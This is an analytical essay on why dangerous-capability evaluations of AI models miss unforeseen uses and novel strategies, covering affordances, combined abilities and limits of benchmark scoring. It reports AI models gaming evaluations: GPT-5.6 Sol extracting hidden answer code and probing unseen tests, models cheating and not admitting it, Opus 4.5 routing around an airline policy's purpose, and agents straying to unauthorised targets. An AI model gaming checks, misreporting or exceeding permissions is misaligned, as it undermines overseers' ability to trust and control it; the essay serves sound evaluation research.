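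CeSIA also describes how Google DeepMind researchers gave Gemini a grammar book and a dictionary of Kalamang, a language with so few speakers that the model had probably never encountered it in training. With both books in its prompt, Gemini could translate Kalamang sentences into English. A tester who only asked for a translation would have correctly concluded that the model did not know the language, but would have missed this ability unless they realised that a user could supply the books.

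Base models, which are trained only to continue text, have also reportedly surprised users by identifying them from their drafts. In one account, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, tried GPT-4's base model as a writing assistant, and it identified him from his draft. In another, a programmer gave a base model two paragraphs of an unpublished blog post. After about two rounds, it produced a link to the place where she kept her drafts, and the link contained her name.

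These are anecdotes, and nobody counted the times when the model guessed wrong or didn't guess. Drexler has also published a lot, which would have made him easier to recognise. But the anecdotes show how many things a tester would have had to get right. The tester would have had to use the base model, since training as an assistant tends to make models reluctant to speculate about people, and let it continue a personal draft instead of asking it a question. They would also have had to recruit a writer with work already online, because the same test would probably have found nothing with a volunteer who had never published.

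In a more recent example, people gave o3 photographs in 2025 and it guessed where they were taken, reasoning in steps as it examined each picture. Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, a reading list on step-by-step reasoning, includes an account by the programmer Simon Willison whose title calls watching o3 do this "surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining". To cover this use, OpenAI's testers would have had to treat the background of the picture, and not the face, as the sensitive part, and imagine a user who already knew who was in it but not where they were.

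In each of these cases, the model stayed the same while people changed what surrounded it. Scaffolds are one way to do that. Sharkey and colleagues describe a scaffold called Tree of Thought, in which one copy of a model proposes several next steps, another judges them, and the system continues with only the most promising. They thought the systems of the time were too unreliable to get the most out of such scaffolds, but slightly better systems might gain a great deal. The RAND agents, which strung together whole attacks two years later, fit that forecast, although RAND could not say how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

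The tools that developers provide still limit what many agents can do. *CrabOS* (2026), a proposal for a new kind of operating system, points out that an agent can't use a function the computer already has unless somebody has packaged it as a tool. It proposes letting agents call the computer's functions through the same monitored entry point that people use, with rules about who may do what. That would make agents more useful but harder to evaluate, because packaged tools at least give evaluators a finite list of things to test.

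### When harmless abilities combine

Some affordances require two abilities together, and a tester who examines each separately will find nothing wrong with either. Spera (2026) formally proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that this can happen.

In the proof, a system is a set of abilities and a list of rules. Under each rule, having certain abilities together makes another available. The closure of a set *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything you can get by starting from *A* and applying the rules until nothing new appears. Some abilities are forbidden, and a set is safe if its closure contains none of them. The theorem is that combining two safe sets can produce an unsafe one.

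Three abilities are enough to show it:

- *u*₁: recognising which café appears in a photograph
- *u*₂: finding a weekly routine in the times of someone's posts
- *f*: predicting where a stranger will be next Tuesday morning (forbidden)

The only rule is that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together give *f*. Then:

- cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}, which is safe. You know a café that the person once visited, but not when they will be there again.
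- cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}, which is safe. You know that the person posts a picture every Tuesday at eight, but not from where.
- cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}, which is unsafe.

The result depends on some rules needing two or more abilities together. If every rule needed only one ability, anything reachable from two abilities combined would be reachable from one of them alone, and separate tests would be enough.

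The mathematics is simple and, as Spera acknowledges, not new. Security researchers have known for decades that attackers can combine harmless-looking privileges into dangerous ones. Spera applies the idea to AI agents and checks how often such rules occur. In 900 recorded tasks from two public collections, 42.6% included a step that needed two or more things at once. Spera works for a company, and a provisional patent covers the method, so an independent replication would be useful. Because the tasks involved everyday tool use, the figure suggests that combinations are common but is not evidence that harmful combinations are common.

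One model may have both abilities, in which case any user can combine what was tested separately. The abilities may also belong to products from different companies, each of which has tested only its own. CeSIA imagines one model that can plan, another that has access to information, and a surrounding system with permission to use tools. The user may also supply what the model lacks. For example, a stalker who already knows the victim's routine needs the model only to identify the café.

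The number of combinations grows quickly. A model with 20 abilities needs 20 separate tests, but those abilities also form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Most of these combinations would be harmless or pointless, and no evaluator would test them all. A developer can avoid some of the problem by testing the whole process that leads to a harmful outcome, as Anthropic does with its long virology tasks. The model can then use any combination of abilities, but the developer still has to name the outcome first.

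Spera's method has a similar limit. It can check a whole set of abilities quickly, but only against rules that somebody has written down. If you delete the rule from the café example, the closure of {*u*₁, *u*₂} is just {*u*₁, *u*₂}, and the method certifies the pair as safe. It therefore only helps auditors who already know which combinations are dangerous but have been checking the parts separately.

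### Unanticipated, emergent or under-elicited

In the more precise sense of the term, an "emergent" ability is one that a larger model has and a smaller model of the same type lacks, though people often use the word for any ability that surprises them. *Unexpected capabilities*, by the European think tank CFG, gives the examples of answering questions in Farsi and doing complex arithmetic, which appeared or improved sharply as developers made models bigger. A model can also have an ability that testers looked for and failed to find. The table compares emergent and missed abilities with unanticipated affordances.

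| Kind of surprise | What the evaluators had done | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent ability | Tested a smaller model, which lacked the ability | The same task on the larger model |
| Under-elicited ability | Tested this model, with poor prompts or tools or too little effort | The same task and model, with better elicitation |
| Unanticipated affordance | Never set the task | A new task, often with a different user, tool or setting |

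A real case can fit more than one row, and step-by-step prompting fits all three. Gwern calls it an emergent capability because it worked with GPT-3 and not with GPT-2. It also revealed an under-elicited ability, since OpenAI had tested arithmetic and got poor results. It was an unanticipated affordance too, because few people would have looked for a way to do multiplication in an adventure game. GPT-4's ability to play Minecraft counts as under-elicited if somebody had already tested the model on the game, and as an unanticipated affordance if nobody had thought to. Spera uses "emergent" in another sense, for an ability that becomes available only through a combination.

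Whether a use is unanticipated also depends on who was supposed to anticipate it. OpenAI probably knew that o3 could work out where a photograph was taken, but the people who shared their holiday pictures probably did not. An evaluation can therefore omit a use that someone at the company could have described.

Some surprising behaviours are not affordances. CFG mentions that users who asked ChatGPT to repeat the term "SolidGoldMagikarp" got a definition of the word "distribute" instead. This was unexpected, but there is little anyone could do with it.

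These distinctions matter mainly because the remedies differ. If OpenAI had treated the o3 case as poor elicitation, it might have worked harder to get the model to identify faces and still not have learned how well the model could locate a street. The concept of an affordance helps evaluators decide what to vary (who is using the model, which tools and documents it has, and where people will use it), although it doesn't show them which uses they have missed. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that a proposal to give a system new affordances should trigger a fresh audit even if the model has not changed.

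## Novel strategies: solutions the test's author did not foresee

People who used o3 to locate strangers had a goal that OpenAI's published tests did not cover. A model can also surprise evaluators on a task they did set, by reaching the goal in a way they had not thought of. The test still produces a score, but it may be far too low or far too high.

### New to whom?

Whether a strategy is novel depends on whom it is new to. In the weakest sense, it is new to the test's author. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 played a customer service agent in a benchmark and found a way to change flights even though the airline's rules seemed to forbid changes. An experienced travel agent might well have known the method, but the grading did not allow for it.

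A strategy can also be new to the user. In *Can AI do novel security research?* (2026), James Kettle, director of research at the web security company PortSwigger, describes asking a model for new attack techniques in a field he had studied for four years. Very little of the output was original. The best of it was old but so obscure that a newcomer might have taken it for a discovery.

In the most demanding sense, a novel strategy is one that is new to human experts. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls this the first time a language model had settled a somewhat famous problem.

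Each sense of "novel" matters for a different reason. If the test's author did not foresee a strategy, the test may score it wrongly, even if the strategy endangers nobody. If the user did not know the strategy, the model has provided uplift, which can greatly help an attacker even if specialists already knew it. If no expert knew it, defenders are probably unprepared, because people mostly build defences against attacks they have heard of.

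### The airline case

The first example comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra in which a model has to serve simulated customers while following a company's written policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a case from the airline section, where the policy prohibits changes to basic economy bookings. When a customer asked for such a change, the grader accepted only a refusal.

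Opus 4.5 often looked for a way to help instead, and it found two. The first was to cancel the booking and make a new one for the dates the customer wanted, which the model reasoned was not a "modification". The second combined two rules from elsewhere in the policy, which let basic economy passengers change their cabin class and let passengers in other classes change their flights. The model proposed to upgrade the customer, change the flight, and optionally downgrade the customer afterwards. The policy allowed each step, but together the steps produced the outcome the policy was meant to prevent, as in Spera's proof about combining harmless abilities.

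Opus 4.5 looked for loopholes at several stages of its training without being told to. The grader marked these conversations as failures, which lowered the model's score. Anthropic's results table gives 70.1% for the original airline section (a footnote says 67.9%), almost the same as the 70% scored by an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic then wrote a corrected version, on which Opus 4.5 scored 87.8% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4%. The corrections also fixed other errors in the tasks and grading, so the loopholes do not account for the whole rise. But anyone comparing the two models only on the original version would have missed a gap of about ten points.

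The episode can be read as useful ingenuity. The model read the policy closely, planned several steps ahead and stayed within the rules as written. In its reasoning about a customer who had to rebook after a death in the family, it wrote "This is heartbreaking", and Anthropic thinks empathy drove the behaviour. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, takes this view and concludes that the model found a better solution for the user than the test called for.

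The other reading is that the model evaded the policy's purpose. An airline that forbids changes to its cheapest tickets presumably wants people who need flexibility to pay for it. An employee who taught every customer the workaround would serve customers at the employer's expense, and few employers would accept the excuse that each step was allowed. The system card also acknowledges this reading, describing a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions.

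When Anthropic also tried stating that the policy was meant to prevent any path to a modification, not only direct ones, the model stopped using the loopholes. This suggests that Opus 4.5 was following the text very literally and not simply trying to please the customer, since a firmer rule should have made less difference to a model set on pleasing. The new wording also covers loopholes that nobody has found yet, because it rules out the outcome rather than a list of methods. But Anthropic knew to reword the policy only because it had seen the model get around it.

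Which reading is right matters less to someone assessing danger than to an airline. On either reading, the model can search a set of rules for a permitted route to a forbidden result. That skill would be just as useful against a bank's controls or a laboratory's purchasing rules, but the benchmark recorded it as a failure. Anthropic now advises against using the airline section to compare models or to measure how well they follow policies.

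### Unforeseen routes and faulty scorers

An unexpected success may also mean the scoring is broken. The UK AI Security Institute counts an action as cheating if it reaches the goal by a shortcut that the task should not permit and either falls outside the task's scope or breaks its rules. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Frontier model evaluations show they cheat* (2026) relays the institute's finding that every model it tested tried to cheat, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked.

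NIST, the US standards agency, uses a broader criterion. It argues that for a measurement to be valid, what matters is whether a solution violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better. This is sensible for judging whether a score means what people think it means, but it puts a brilliant new method in the same class as a doctored result, because the evaluator intended neither.

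Two further questions help to separate them. Did the model achieve the real goal the task stands for, and could it have used the same means outside the test? Suppose a model has to fix a bug in a program. If it uses an algorithm the test's author had never considered, and the program now works, both answers are yes and the route is legitimate. If it edits the test so that a broken program passes, it has not achieved the goal. If it finds the official fix in a later version of the code left on the test machine, the program works, but the same method would fail on a new bug, which has no official fix to find. The airline case is hard to classify because the answer to the first question depends on whether the real goal was the customer's or the airline's.

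Both kinds of surprise are much older than language models. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and selected them for speed. Some grew tall and briefly gained speed by falling over instead of walking. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets. The agent drove in circles, hitting the same few targets, and never finished the race. The same year, the Go program AlphaGo played move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, and commentators at first took it for a mistake. Professionals came to admire the move, which exploited no flaw in the scoring because the rules of Go determine who wins.

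Evaluators can measure cheating directly by setting tasks that have no honest solution. NIST reports that researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, which models could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. This method works only because the researchers know beforehand that no legitimate solution exists, whereas on an ordinary task someone has to look at what the model did to tell whether it cheated.

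Discarding the cheating runs would be a mistake, at least when testing for dangerous abilities. An attacker has no reason to respect an evaluator's intentions, and a cheat can reveal an ability that the task was not meant to measure, as when o3 tampered with the timer in METR's test. NIST keeps some of this information by giving its automated reviewers a list of known types of cheating for each benchmark, an "other" category, and a separate flag for unintended solutions.

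### How scoring hides a new route

The two usual ways of scoring an agent hide novel strategies in opposite ways. One is a step-by-step rubric, which awards marks for the steps its author expected. Suppose a task has ten expected steps, worth one mark each, and the pass mark is seven. A model that reaches the goal by a shortcut skipping five of them gets only five marks and fails. Anthropic's guide warns that graders written in code are brittle when a valid solution departs from the expected pattern. In one of its examples, a task about repairing a login flaw, the grader requires the agent to open files in a particular folder, edit a file and run the tests. An agent that repaired the flaw from somewhere else in the program could lose marks.

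Scoring only the outcome avoids this problem because any route that works gets full credit, but the score doesn't show which route the model took. A model that succeeds in 12 of 20 runs scores 60%, whether all 12 used the textbook method or three used one that nobody had seen before. Those three runs could be the most important result of the evaluation. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* points out that an agent may demonstrate a dangerous capability even in a run that fails. Evaluators would find the new method or the dangerous capability only by reading the agent's logs closely.

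The error can be large. The same paper examined the airline section of τ-Bench, the predecessor of the benchmark that Opus 4.5 took, using a measure that counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts. Because of errors and ambiguities in the tasks, the published measure understated by nearly 50% what leading agents could do.

Anthropic's guide also offers a rule of thumb that if a leading model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is more likely to be broken than the model incapable. A score of zero prompts product engineers to check the grader, but people testing for dangerous capabilities are under much less pressure to do so, because zero is the reassuring result. The guide recommends writing a reference solution to prove that each task is solvable and that the grader accepts a correct answer. This is worth doing, but it doesn't show that the grader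 would accept a correct solution the test's author did not foresee.

### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR could not get a usable measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol because the model used strategies METR had not foreseen. OpenAI had given METR access to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the figure METR normally reports. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out about tests it was not supposed to see.

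METR calculated the time horizon in three ways, depending on how it treated these runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have done the task honestly |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining tasks are representative |
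| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported | The shortcut is as good as the intended solution |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though all of them come from the same runs. None of the assumptions behind them is very plausible. A model that takes a shortcut may or may not have been able to do the work, since it may never have tried the intended method. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the informative ones for a model this capable. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or longer, so the two higher estimates lie in a range where the test has almost no tasks.

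METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Even the lowest depends on how many of the shortcuts METR detected, since an undetected cheat counts as a success. METR also thinks the rate of cheating varies with the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, much as the airline loopholes did.

METR still had to judge how dangerous the model was. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research, and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. That may well be right, but the evidence came from outside the evaluation. METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

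### Strategies that experts had not found

For safety, a model's ability to invent something new to human experts matters more than its ability to outwit a grader. By late 2026, the clearest evidence of such invention came from mathematics. OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and in October the company released 706 significant results at once. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

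The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers within a day. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work, which began with an easier version of the problem and moved to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude suggested a key step near the end. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

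Few people expected this. Williams reports that superforecasters had put the chance of another Millennium problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, being solved by the end of the year at 10%. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. An evaluator who drew up a list of tasks in the summer and left this one off as out of reach would have been following expert opinion, which is therefore a poor guide to what such a list can safely leave out.

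The proof is also a large-scale example of outcome-only scoring. Lean accepts any valid argument, so it cannot penalise a route that nobody foresaw, but it also does not identify what is new. Mathematicians had long believed the hypothesis was true, and they wanted a proof for the ideas in it. Several days after the announcement, they still could not say what those ideas were. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true", McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that this may be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's 37th move. But Go players could see that move and start learning from it, whereas no human has read this entire proof.

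People disagree about how far such inventiveness extends beyond mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Williams thinks the ability may not generalise far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming. Under either view, it could cause problems in computer security, where an attacker can usually tell quickly whether an attack has worked.

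Kettle's experiment is the most detailed test of this so far. He chose HTTP desync attacks, in which a website misidentifies where one visitor's request ends and another's begins, because he knew the field well enough to recognise when a seemingly new idea was an old one. He first tested whether leading models could reinvent a technique that he had worked out himself and never published, so that they could not have memorised it. They never did when asked a plain question. When he narrowed the question and ruled out one unhelpful answer, they succeeded 5% of the time. He then added a hint, the earlier idea that had led him to the technique, and the success rate fell to zero because the models focused on the wrong part of it. Shortly before publication he repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and the same hint raised the rate to 30%. Because he tested only one technique,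 the figures are better evidence that models are improving than of how often they can reinvent techniques.

A tester who asked those first models the plain question would have concluded that AI could not invent attacks in this field. Kettle instead built the models into a system that followed his own research method. According to PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026), the system broke 138 technical specifications into 15,000 fragments, used them as inspiration for 30,000 possible attacks, and tried these on live websites whose owners had authorised security testing. It confirmed about 700 vulnerable systems, including banks and government infrastructure. The most productive idea, which exposed more than 200 websites, came from a line in a specification that Kettle says he would never have paid much attention to.

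Asked whether AI can do novel security research autonomously, Kettle answers "Absolutely". His system did work autonomously once it was running, but he had designed the search, and he rebuilt the checks whenever agents found ways to satisfy them without a successful attack. Some agents also strayed to targets they had no permission to test. When he asked the system to reason from its findings to new ideas, it made small connections but struggled with the larger leaps that he could see himself.

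Kettle writes that neither he nor the system would have made the most important discovery alone. The system traced a particular flaw to a more general mistake in how servers process messages, but only on some runs. Kettle recognised that this amounted to a new class of attack and validated it. He may be biased, since he judged his own system's originality and works for a company that sells security tools, but he did look for earlier work and reports a partial overlap with another researcher's.

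A second case from 2026 supports the same conclusion. Calif's *Claude + Humans vs nginx* describes how security researchers and Claude worked on a flaw in nginx, a widely used web server. The researchers decided which obstacle to attack, and Claude did the detailed technical work, testing their ideas faster than they could. The write-up leaves open whether Claude did not come up with the ideas itself because of a limit of the model or because of what it had been told.

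Evaluations that test a model alone, or with a novice, would miss most of what happened in these cases. A capable expert can choose the direction, notice which odd results matter and discard the rest. Anthropic's biology red-teaming pairs the model with specialists, but the specialist must also be able to tell what is original, because someone new to Kettle's field would have been impressed by the wrong results.

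Kettle's checks also limited what he could find. He warns that an overly specific check finds only what its designer expects and misses the best discoveries, so his main check looked for any sign that one request had disturbed the response to another, whatever form the disturbance took. Even so, the system at first ignored every other kind of dangerous behaviour that it triggered. After he added a way to flag odd responses, it found a previously unknown flaw in Apache Traffic Server, a widely deployed product. The system also missed a vulnerable login server that his collaborators had broken into, because a bug in his testing software was spoiling every attack of a certain form. When he fixed the bug, he found many working attacks that the system had invented months earlier.

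## Does a low score on known tasks rule out unlisted uses?

Until Kettle fixed the bug in his testing software, his records showed no successful attacks of one form, although his system had already invented many. Low scores on tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead in a similar way. The argument that they do not show a model to be safe has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The list of tests is finite, and evaluators draw its tasks from known threat models.
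2. Some harmful uses lie outside the list.
3. Performance on the list does not bound performance outside it.
4. Therefore, a low score on the list does not rule out harmful uses.

If "rule out" means "prove impossible", the conclusion is easy to accept but not very useful, since tests of drugs and bridges can't prove harm impossible either. A regulator wants to know how far a low score should lower the estimated chance of danger. Suppose your initial estimate is a 20% chance that a model can do something seriously harmful that isn't on the list. If models with such an ability get low scores as often as models without it, the chance stays at 20%. If only 10% of the models with the ability get low scores, compared with 90% of those without it, the chance falls to 2.7%. The dispute is therefore mostly about premise 3, and in particular about how strongly listed and unlisted abilities are correlated.

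### Finite lists and known threats

People rely on exams even though every exam has a limited number of questions. A poll of a thousand people can estimate the opinions of a whole country well, so a few hundred well-chosen tasks might give a good estimate of what a model can do.

A poll works because pollsters choose people at random from the population. Evaluators can't choose tasks at random from all the uses of a model, because nobody has a list of them, so they base their tasks on the threats they know about. More of these tasks will make the estimate more precise for those threats, but won't extend it to others.

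Covering all possible tasks evenly would take far too many tests. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) notes that users can combine tasks in arbitrary ways, such as solving an equation through Latin poetry. The number of tests needed for a given level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary. With ten settings for each, three ways of varying a task give 1,000 combinations, and nine give a billion. Premise 1 is therefore sound, although the reliance on known threat models matters more than the finite length of the list.

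### The uses of a screwdriver

People who used o3 to locate strangers had found one harmful use outside the list. An argument by the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman would imply that every such list is incomplete. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (Kauffman, 2013) asks whether anyone can name all the uses of a screwdriver. You can drive a screw with it, open a can of paint, wedge a door, stab someone, or tie it to a stick to spear fish and then rent out the spear for a share of the catch. Kauffman argues that because the number of uses is indefinite and they have no natural order as whole numbers do, no step-by-step procedure can list them all or, in general, search for a new one. From this he argues that no law could predict the course of evolution, because living things keep finding new uses for parts they already have.

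Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The world is not a theorem*, go further and argue that set theory does not apply to affordances, so there can be no mathematical theory of them. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, extend the argument to AI. They give the example of an engine block, which can also serve as a tractor chassis, hold down papers or crack coconuts. You can't deduce one of these uses from another, because the sharp corners that crack a coconut are irrelevant to holding down papers. In their view, an algorithm works by deduction from the categories its designers gave it, so it can combine those categories but can't discover a property outside them. They compare this to Lego bricks, which allow a vast number of combinations but not everything that someone with sticky tape and a cutter could make. They conclude that only living things, which have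 goals of their own, can find truly new affordances, and that ordinary computers will never achieve artificial general intelligence.

If nobody can list every use, evaluators' lists will always be incomplete. If algorithms cannot find new uses, models could not invent truly new attacks, which would be reassuring, but evaluators also could not automate the search for new uses.

Later results in mathematics count against the claim about algorithms. Roli and colleagues present mathematical discovery as an example of insight that no algorithm captures, and cite Andrew Wiles, who compared his work on Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling through a series of dark rooms. A language model has since resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, and a mathematician working with Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis. Roli and colleagues anticipated the objection that programs often surprise people, and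 replied that a chess program's surprising moves still follow from its rules. But if Kettle's 30,000 attack ideas also count as mere combinations, the limit they describe offers little protection, because combinations can be dangerous enough.

The claim about lists holds up better, though it isn't proven. Any written description of a use is a string of characters, so a computer that printed every possible string, shortest first, would eventually list every describable use. This is useless in practice, because there are more than 10⁷¹ strings of fifty letters and spaces, nearly all of them are gibberish, and the procedure doesn't separate the uses that work from the rest. *Towards a logic of affordances* (2025) contradicts Kauffman and Roli by defining an affordance in terms of sets, as a relation between actors, objects and environments that have certain properties. Even with that definition,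 somebody still has to find out which combinations belong to the relation.

Researchers now ask language models to draw up such lists. *CreativityBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can repurpose objects, includes instructions for generating six uses for one part of an object, one normal and one for each of five levels of emergency. The instructions exclude uses that are "too rare or uncommon to be practically meaningful". This makes sense for a benchmark, but an evaluator looking for overlooked dangers would want the rare uses too.

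### Starting from harms instead

Even if Kauffman is right that a list of uses must be incomplete, the missing uses need not be dangerous. A prison governor who wants to keep a workshop safe starts from injuries and escapes, works back to what they require, and counts the tools at the end of the day, rather than trying to list everything a prisoner could do with a screwdriver. There are far fewer kinds of harm than uses of a language model, so evaluators can likewise list harms and work backwards, as members of the Frontier Model Forum already do for cyberattacks.

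Starting from a harm would have caught some of the uses that tests missed. Anyone who started from stalking would soon have asked how a stalker finds the victim, and photographs are an obvious answer. The test was more likely missing because OpenAI's three categories of severe risk did not include stalking than because nobody thought of it.

It is hard to choose how broadly to describe the harms. "Many people die" covers a huge range of events, but evaluators can't test a model on it directly. They can test "a novice makes a known virus from purchased DNA," but that leaves out every other way of causing an epidemic. To get from the broad description to a full set of specific ones, they have to ask at each step what could cause the next one. That requires listing means, so they face a smaller version of Kauffman's problem. The researchers in the RAND cyberattack trial had identified the right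 harm and a plausible series of steps, but they didn't test what would happen if a novice handed the whole job to an agent until a later study.

Some harms are also new. Nobody could have listed credit card fraud before credit cards existed, although the general category of theft would have covered it.

Working backwards from a harm is most useful when every way of causing it requires the same step. Anyone who wants to start an epidemic must obtain a pathogen, so a defender can guard access to pathogens without knowing the rest of the plan. Fraud and harassment can be carried out in many ways that share no such step. For those, a list of harms gives evaluators useful categories but not a complete set of tests.

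Evaluators might not need a complete list of dangerous uses, however. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart observe that evaluations could in principle assess the risk of misuse if evaluators were better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. A use that no attacker finds does no harm through misuse. Evaluators have some advantages, such as access to versions of a model without safety training and the ability to fine-tune it for dangerous tasks. They lose these advantages if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A hostile state with its own specialists may also be better than evaluators at finding dangerous uses. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats.

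Premise 2 is almost certainly true, since people have already found harmful uses that were missing from published tests. Kauffman's argument does not help estimate how many such uses remain or how serious they are.

### Lower bounds without upper bounds

The best-known argument for premise 3 is Barnett and Thiergart's claim that evaluations establish lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds. A model that breaks into a practice network can do at least that much. If it fails, the evaluators learn only that it failed with the prompts, tools and effort they used. They have no principled way to tell whether they elicited its best performance. More training, a better scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model could turn the failure into a success.

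Their main example comes from cybersecurity. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow flaws in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Researchers on a project called Naptime then built a new scaffold for the same model. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

Barnett and Thiergart also point out that models can learn from what a user puts in the prompt, as Gemini did with the Kalamang grammar book. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might reach the required level that way. Fine-tuning can reveal some hidden abilities, but only where people have examples to train on, and nobody has examples of undiscovered types of attack.

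They regard the lack of upper bounds as a limit that more thorough testing cannot overcome. That seems too strong as a general rule. Babbage-002, an old and small OpenAI model, answered only about 10% of the questions in one large collection of benchmarks, and there is little reason to worry that it has a hidden ability to design weapons. But this confidence depends on a theory about how a model's abilities fit together, not just on a failed weapons test. Extending it to much stronger models requires the theory to be right about them too. Defenders of task-based testing need such a theory, and they have three main ones.

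### General ability as a predictor

The first theory is that a model that does badly on the listed tasks will do badly on most others. There is good evidence that models' abilities are correlated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not far below the 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor, a hidden quantity that statisticians infer from how scores rise and fall together, accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for creativity, with one factor accounting for 81.5% of the variation among 83 models across six creative domains.

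A better test is to predict models' scores on one benchmark from their scores on the others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, did this with 96 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work. A simple average of the other eleven scores explained 77% of the variation on the work benchmarks. The other three work benchmarks stayed among the predictors, which made the test easier, and Zhu acknowledges that withholding all four at once would have been a stricter test.

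Other researchers have used general ability to predict the performance of stronger models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied a related technique to 77 models. Three components, which they interpret as general, reasoning and programming ability, explained about 97% of the variation in standard benchmark scores. They then used such components to predict performance on more complex tasks:

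log(*E* / (1 − *E*)) ≈ α + β₁*S*₁ + β₂*S*₂ + β₃*S*₃

Here *E* is a model's error rate on the complex task, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃ are its levels of the three abilities. The expression on the left makes errors fall along an S-shaped curve as ability grows. The researchers estimated α and the β values from models no stronger than GPT-3.5 and accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent.

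Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, look at individual questions instead. They define 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of social sciences, and use a language model to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on how much of each they demand, from 0 to 5 or more. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) on four scales and a question demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The method predicts failure because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2.

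Zhou and colleagues judged such predictions by how often the method gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. Across 15 models, the average was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for entirely new benchmarks. For o1, the most accurate of the models tested, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The method works beyond the tasks it learned from, but it gets worse as tasks become less familiar, and the drop was larger for reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to gaps in the range of questions and a shortage of very hard ones, which better data might fix.

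These methods only work on tasks that somebody has described, and that limitation matters more here than their accuracy. Ruan and colleagues' formula needs some weaker models' scores on the new task, and Zhou and colleagues' method needs the new task's questions in order to rate their demands. Both can extend a test to described tasks with little extra work, but they can't make specific predictions about a use that nobody has thought of.

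A model with low ability on every scale will fail at any very demanding task, including those nobody has described, which is why nobody needs to worry about Babbage-002. But this limits only how difficult a task the model can do, not how much harm it can cause. For example, the method for unmasking pseudonymous accounts consists of summarising, searching and ranking, none of which is very demanding for a current model.

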